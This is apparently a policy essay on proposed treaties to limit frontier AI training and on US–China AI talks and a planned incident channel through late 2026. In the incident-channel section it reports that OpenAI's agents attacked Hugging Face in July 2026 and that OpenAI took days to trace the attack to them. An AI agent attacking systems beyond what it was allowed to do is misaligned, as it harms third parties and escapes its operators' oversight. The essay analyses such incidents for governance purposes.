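| Council | The United States and China at first; consensus | 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council; mostly majority votes |
| Medium-sized training runs | Both governments' inspectors must approve | No reply within 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time |
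| Information about those runs | Goes to the American and Chinese governments | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Amendments | The council decides alone | Any member can block them |

Two governments could set up the first arrangement fairly quickly. The second would take longer, because it needs a new international agency and elections to its council, but no single country could veto an inspection.

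### A pause that depends on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes a third proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty that would let development continue unless audits revealed an unacceptable risk. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would need to be audited. Government AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings, while accredited private firms could audit the company's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that development paused. The United States and China would both need to be members.

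Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the compute threshold. The proposals they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and some added higher thresholds above which only an international laboratory could work. Their own treaty makes no exception for such a laboratory.

A trigger saves negotiators from having to make a forecast, and it also lets governments that disagree about the danger sign the same treaty. Suppose a long halt would mean a loss of 100 units for a country, and the treaty requires a halt only if auditors find an unacceptable risk. A sceptical government puts the chance of such a finding at 5%, while a worried one puts it at 70%. The sceptical government would lose 100 units from an immediate halt, but its expected loss from the conditional treaty is only 5. The worried government accepts the treaty because it expects a halt to follow. The sceptical government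 would refuse a treaty that set a fixed date for the halt.

But their disagreement returns as soon as an auditor reports a problem, because the sceptical party signed expecting never to pause and now has a strong reason to question the finding.

Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a test can greatly change the result, and that the UK AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who observed that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. Answering questions about viruses is different from helping an amateur make one. Righetti suggested designing tests that would persuade a doubtful policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's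 help.

The burden of proof could cause an even bigger dispute. Under the proposal, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the next sentence requires a pause if they determine that it does. For many models, they will not be able to establish either. Testers of OpenAI's Astra could not, so its development should have stopped under the first sentence but could have continued under the second.

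Governments would also argue over whose institute decides. Scholefield and colleagues expect that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's test results for American models. The proposal relies on the institutes recognising each other's results but has no procedure for settling a disagreement.

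Suppose that two institutes can both test a model. Each has a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and their errors are independent. The rule for combining their findings then matters a great deal:

| Rule | Dangerous model continues | Safe model pauses |
|---|---|---|
| One institute decides | 30% | 10% |
| Either can order a pause | 9% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 1% |

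Requiring both institutes to agree before ordering a pause would let through half the dangerous models. Allowing either institute to order one would be much safer, but each government would suspect the other of using false alarms to hold back its rival's companies. A compromise might be to let either institute order a short pause that ends automatically unless an independent panel confirms that the model is dangerous.

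MIRI's researchers have a more basic objection to waiting for a trigger, which is that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every copy of it as well as any further training. Audits during development would reduce this problem only if the institutes recognised the danger in an unfinished model and stopped its training.

### The campaign for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, with no fixed end date. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement that year, according to a version of the MIRI paper that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference.

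ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has focused on legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its statement, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The statement warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asked the British government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a much smaller demand than a treaty to ban it.

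The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, has also worked on treaty texts. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil for a global cap of 10²¹ FLOP, with a yearly meeting in Geneva to review it. A later plan he helped write, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would rule out superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would know how long they had to prepare, but nobody can be sure that 20 years would be enough.

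By late 2026, governments had not gone nearly as far as the draft treaties. The declaration led by Finland and Norway calls for human control of AI, which a country can support without agreeing to stop building more powerful systems.

### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues accept Amodei's point that others could overtake the countries that stopped. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without involving anyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

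Their main answer is to control chips. Only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and a few companies dominate the supply. Taiwan, where most of these chips are made, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. These controls would hinder a country outside the treaty, but it could still use chips that have already been sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers may have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, 100,000 of these could complete a training run at the cap in under three hours. A site that large would be hard to hide, but smaller ones might escape notice for long enough to finish a run.

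A halt would be expensive for industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI capabilities and impose costs on companies and financial markets. Companies could still sell access to existing models, and governments might compensate them for chips, but that would not replace the income investors expect from future models. The case for accepting these losses depends on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which means most gave a lower figure. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand and expects AI to cure diseases could reasonably oppose a halt.

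The halt would also give the two governments in charge a great deal of power. They could decide which data centres operate, track researchers' movements and amend the treaty without asking the other members. Existing models could keep running, so the countries that had built the best ones would keep an advantage that others could not legally match. India rejected the test ban over a similar inequality. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present race creates more, because whoever wins it could use AI for surveillance and repression. That is a fair reply to people who would leave AI to the market, but it doesn't show that two governments need this much control. The 15-seat council on the book's website would spread that control somewhat more widely.

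Inspections could leak secrets in both directions. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may read a developer's code and data but may not take copies away, and sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks. Yet the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so a French or Indian company would in effect be reporting its medium-sized training runs to both. Stolen methods would be less useful during a halt, because nobody could legally apply them to a larger model, but they would become very valuable if the agreement collapsed. The website's draft handles the problem better because the agency normally keeps this information to itself.

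Some critics may object to writing a treaty before governments want one. A detailed text gives opponents something to attack, and supporters can start treating its numbers as tests of loyalty. The preamble of the MIRI draft makes this worse by expressing the members' alarm that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues hope to attract governments that worry mainly about unemployment or cyberattacks, but those governments would have to endorse that prediction to sign.

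On the other hand, political opportunities can be short, and negotiators who already have a draft can use them, as those working on the landmine treaty did with Austria's draft. A draft by private researchers also doesn't bind governments, so they can use only the parts they like. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts wrote a model convention for eliminating nuclear weapons in phases, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. Twenty years later, the states that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty chose a much simpler text and left the timetable for elimination to be decided later.

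Two legal scholars, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, have proposed an approach that stops short of a complete draft treaty. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, governments would first agree on a framework convention with general duties and a way to verify compliance. The convention would also list the more specific agreements to follow and set a timeline for negotiating each. The ozone talks worked in much the same way. Governments could sign such a convention without accepting a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would still have a deadline for starting negotiations on one.

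## US–China steps on AI since 2024

An agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would achieve little without the United States and China. Since 2024 the two governments have made each other several promises about AI, none of them legally binding.

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round of talks while Joe Biden was president. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

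The next step came eighteen months later, in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, the presidents agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. In practice the new administration had started over, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News counts the September session as the first AI dialogue in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins"), leaving out the earlier Geneva talks.

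In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting followed nine days later.

| Step | What the two sides promised | What anyone could check | Whether their accounts agree |
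|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the meeting | That officials met | Each side stressed its own complaints |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing | Yes, in writing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI safety | That talks took place, as they did in September | Apparently, since both took part |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, another exchange by November and an incident channel | Whether officials meet and whether somebody answers | Yes, except on what to call AI |
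| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | An exchange of testing methods, which he "expected" | Whether officials exchanged anything, though only the governments would know | He spoke for the American side only |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human role in military decisions, according to Bessent | Nothing | No |

The promises about human control would matter most if the governments kept them, and those are the ones that nobody can check.

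In their September accounts, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "AI". A larger discrepancy followed in Shenzhen.

Beijing also sees the talks as part of wider efforts to govern AI. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked whether the new mechanism reflected the narrower American focus on safety and warnings more than China's preference for global rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026). He didn't say whether China's position had changed.

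### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC in three different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). A ship whose defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break the first rule, probably not the second, and certainly not the third.

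In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints beside Bessent's, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi was proposing this rather than describing an agreement. Both sides also pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. These accounts neither contradict nor confirm Bessent's version. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement.

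The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima covered only one decision, and both governments put it in writing. The agreement Bessent described covers far more, but the public record of it is a television interview he gave. The presidents may have agreed to exactly what he described, but without a Chinese text, a Chinese official could more easily deny it in two years.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reported. This was a real change of tone from September, when he had said there would be no brakes, but so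 far it is only a change of tone.

Both armed forces also have strong reasons to hand more decisions to machines. In September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He agreed with the principle of human control but warned that commanders under pressure would come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions humans must keep. He also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. As a next step, the two governments could write some together, which would take few resources and force them to define "major".

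### The November exchange and the Miami summit

The Korea Times said the exchange promised by November apparently referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise when the presidents talked. United Daily News reported a more specific plan for officials to meet on the 27th, evidently of November, and said the two teams were preparing the session through the trade talks. On the 24th, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November. These reports all predate the session, so they show that the two governments planned it but not whether it took place.

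Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The reported agenda is mostly trade. According to AsiaOne, they would apparently have to finalise tariff cuts and decide what happens to the tariff truce. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan could cover AI, but neither president has publicly said that it will.

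### How an incident channel would work

The two governments agreed in September to set up the channel, and in November Bessent still said they "are establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

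Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government would have nothing to pass on to the other. California's rules would be too slow for this. Since January 2026 they have required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but they normally allow 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly concern attacks on the operators' own networks and fit less well when a company's AI agent attacks someone else's.

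A reporting duty also works only if the company knows what its systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have known about the attack days before Washington could have warned it. The two governments therefore need to use the channel to ask questions as well as to send warnings, and each needs the power to make its companies search their records overnight.

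The next step is to set a threshold for notifying the other country. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds, which could be combined in a scale like this one. The first row and the response times are illustrative.

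| Incident | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent probes a foreign website and does no damage | Technical staff log it for a monthly summary |
| An agent gains unauthorised access to a system in the other country (Triolo's example) | Technical staff send an alert within hours |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital (from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution) | Staff send an alert at once and inform ministers |
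| An incident affects nuclear command systems (from Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings) | The two leaders speak as soon as possible |

Governments will probably want to set the threshold for sending an alert too high. Suppose the embarrassment of sending an alert would do a government 1 unit of harm, while retaliation for a supposed attack would do it 1,000. It should then send the alert whenever staying silent carries more than a 0.1% chance of retaliation. But the officials who decide would be certain to suffer the embarrassment, and they may well persuade themselves that the other side won't notice.

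Sisson also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two may look identical to the victim. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

An alert about an AI intrusion could be more believable if it arrives before the other side discovers the intrusion. Suppose that 15 of every 20 intrusions by American AI agents into Chinese networks are accidents and five are deliberate. If Washington says "accident" each time Beijing discovers one, Beijing learns nothing new, and the chance that the claim is true stays at 75%. Now suppose that Washington instead reports every accident before Beijing notices it and includes the details needed to shut the agent out. Sending such an alert about a deliberate intrusion would mean losing access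 to the network, so Washington would perhaps try it as a bluff in only one of the five deliberate cases. Of the 16 alerts, 15 would then be honest, or about 94%.

Triolo thought the channel would need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export controls, so Chinese officials may hesitate to tell the department about weaknesses in their systems.

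According to Triolo, the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert can reveal what a new model can do and which safeguards failed, and the reply can reveal which networks the other government is watching. Chow reported that some former American officials support the talks because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing reason to be wary of sharing information. To limit what it discloses, an alert could contain only what the victim needs: the time, the affected addresses, whether the intrusion is continuing and how to block it. Each side could also promise not to use alerts as grounds for sanctions.

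The two governments can verify some of this. Staff can send test messages every week and time the replies. Each government can also compare the alerts it receives with the intrusions it finds on its own networks. If China found ten intrusions by American agents but had been alerted to only six, it would have a reason to ask about the other four. But it couldn't be sure that Washington had hidden them, since the companies might not have known about them.

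### A line that one side can cut

China has tended to withdraw from communication channels when relations are worst, which is when they are most useful. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but used it little after that, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In July 2024 China halted nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

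Since then the two armed forces have been rebuilding contacts. A working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, and the two governments have promised to complete a memorandum on crisis communication.

An AI channel might last longer than the military ones because a government whose system has caused an incident has an urgent reason to call, and refusing to listen would mainly hurt the country under attack. The two governments could make refusal harder by using written messages, which arrive even if one side doesn't want to talk, and by having technical staff at both ends who can read them without political permission. Moscow and Washington also chose written messages in 1963, when they set up a teleprinter link instead of a telephone line. But Beijing could still order its staff to stop replying, which would not breach the September agreement.

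### New chip controls before the summit

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The previous rules had restricted which chips China could buy but still let it rent them. Bessent's Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, helped draft the new controls. They were the strictest measure either government took on AI that month and, unlike anything agreed in Shenzhen, they have the force of law.

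China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't settle the matter, according to The Straits Times. One available countermeasure was a suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November, the same date that United Daily News gives for the AI session. At about the same time, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service (2026) reported that Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry responded to a question about the agreement by saying that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI.

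The summit went ahead anyway, and neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. This suggests that the AI talks can survive a serious dispute over technology, though perhaps only because they avoid the issues the two sides are fighting over.

Washington could offer to ease the controls in return for inspections under a later limit on computing. But the controls also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to trace. Bessent noted that China was ordering few of the chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply.

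He also gave the clearest reason for not slowing down. He said Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Anyone who believes this will see a mutual limit as dangerous, because it would freeze the lead that supposedly keeps the country safe. Trump said more simply that "whoever wins SI wins." China hasn't offered to slow down either. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths and stop guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). That is an argument for fewer American controls more than for mutual restraint.

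### Do the steps prepare limits or replace them?

The best argument that these steps prepare the way for limits is that a working channel and a treaty share some requirements. Both governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, employ people who can judge this and require companies to report incidents. A treaty with a conditional trigger would need the same reports to establish when the trigger had been reached. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would take the talks beyond warnings.

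Some experts who support the talks doubt they will lead that far. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, although he valued the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought Trump felt free to hold these discussions because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, that confidence makes the talks possible but also removes much of the American interest in a limit, as Dulles's reasoning did in 1955.

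It is harder to show that the steps have replaced anything. The hotline didn't displace a cap on training runs, because Washington and Beijing weren't negotiating one. The steps could still weaken pressure for regulation, since Trump can now answer calls for it by pointing to his guardrails with Xi. Some members of Congress are making such calls. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote after the summit that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. There is no sign yet that the Shenzhen understanding has weakened that pressure.

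The preparation argument depends on steps the two governments haven't yet taken. It would be much stronger if both adopted a reporting duty by the end of 2027 and ran a joint test of the channel. If the governments only met again and praised the dialogue, the critics would have the stronger case.

### Steps without a shared goal

The United States and China have not agreed on any long-term goal for AI. Their dialogue is officially meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. "Human control" is the closest they have to a shared aim, but one side applies it to military operations and the other to AI in general. Neither has said whether human control would ever require limits on how powerful AI systems become.

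The steps were probably easier to agree on because they were not tied to a cap or a wider international scheme. Nobody had proposed a cap, so neither government could hold up the hotline by demanding one first, as India held up the test ban over a timetable for disarmament. Trump, who opposes any international scheme to govern AI, might never have accepted a channel presented as the first stage of one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was simply to start discussing how each country sees the risks.

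Without a goal, it is hard to decide what information the channel should collect. If officials expected to negotiate a limit on self-improving systems, they would ask companies to report every case in which a model altered its own training. They don't need that information if they only want to prevent a misunderstanding, but it would be difficult to recover later. Nobody could say the talks were behind schedule, either, because the last promised step was another exchange.

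The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. Trump has two years left in office, and Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, want stricter chip controls. The Geneva talks didn't continue after the last change of president. A written goal wouldn't guarantee that the current talks continue after the next one, but a new administration would have to reject the goal openly to abandon it.

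The action plan that Trump and Xi ordered in Shenzhen would be a natural place to set a date for the next piece of work, as governments did in the ozone talks of 1985. The two presidents could ask their officials to report by the end of 2027 on which AI systems neither country should build until it can show that people are able to shut them down. The plan wouldn't need to name a cap or a date for reaching it.
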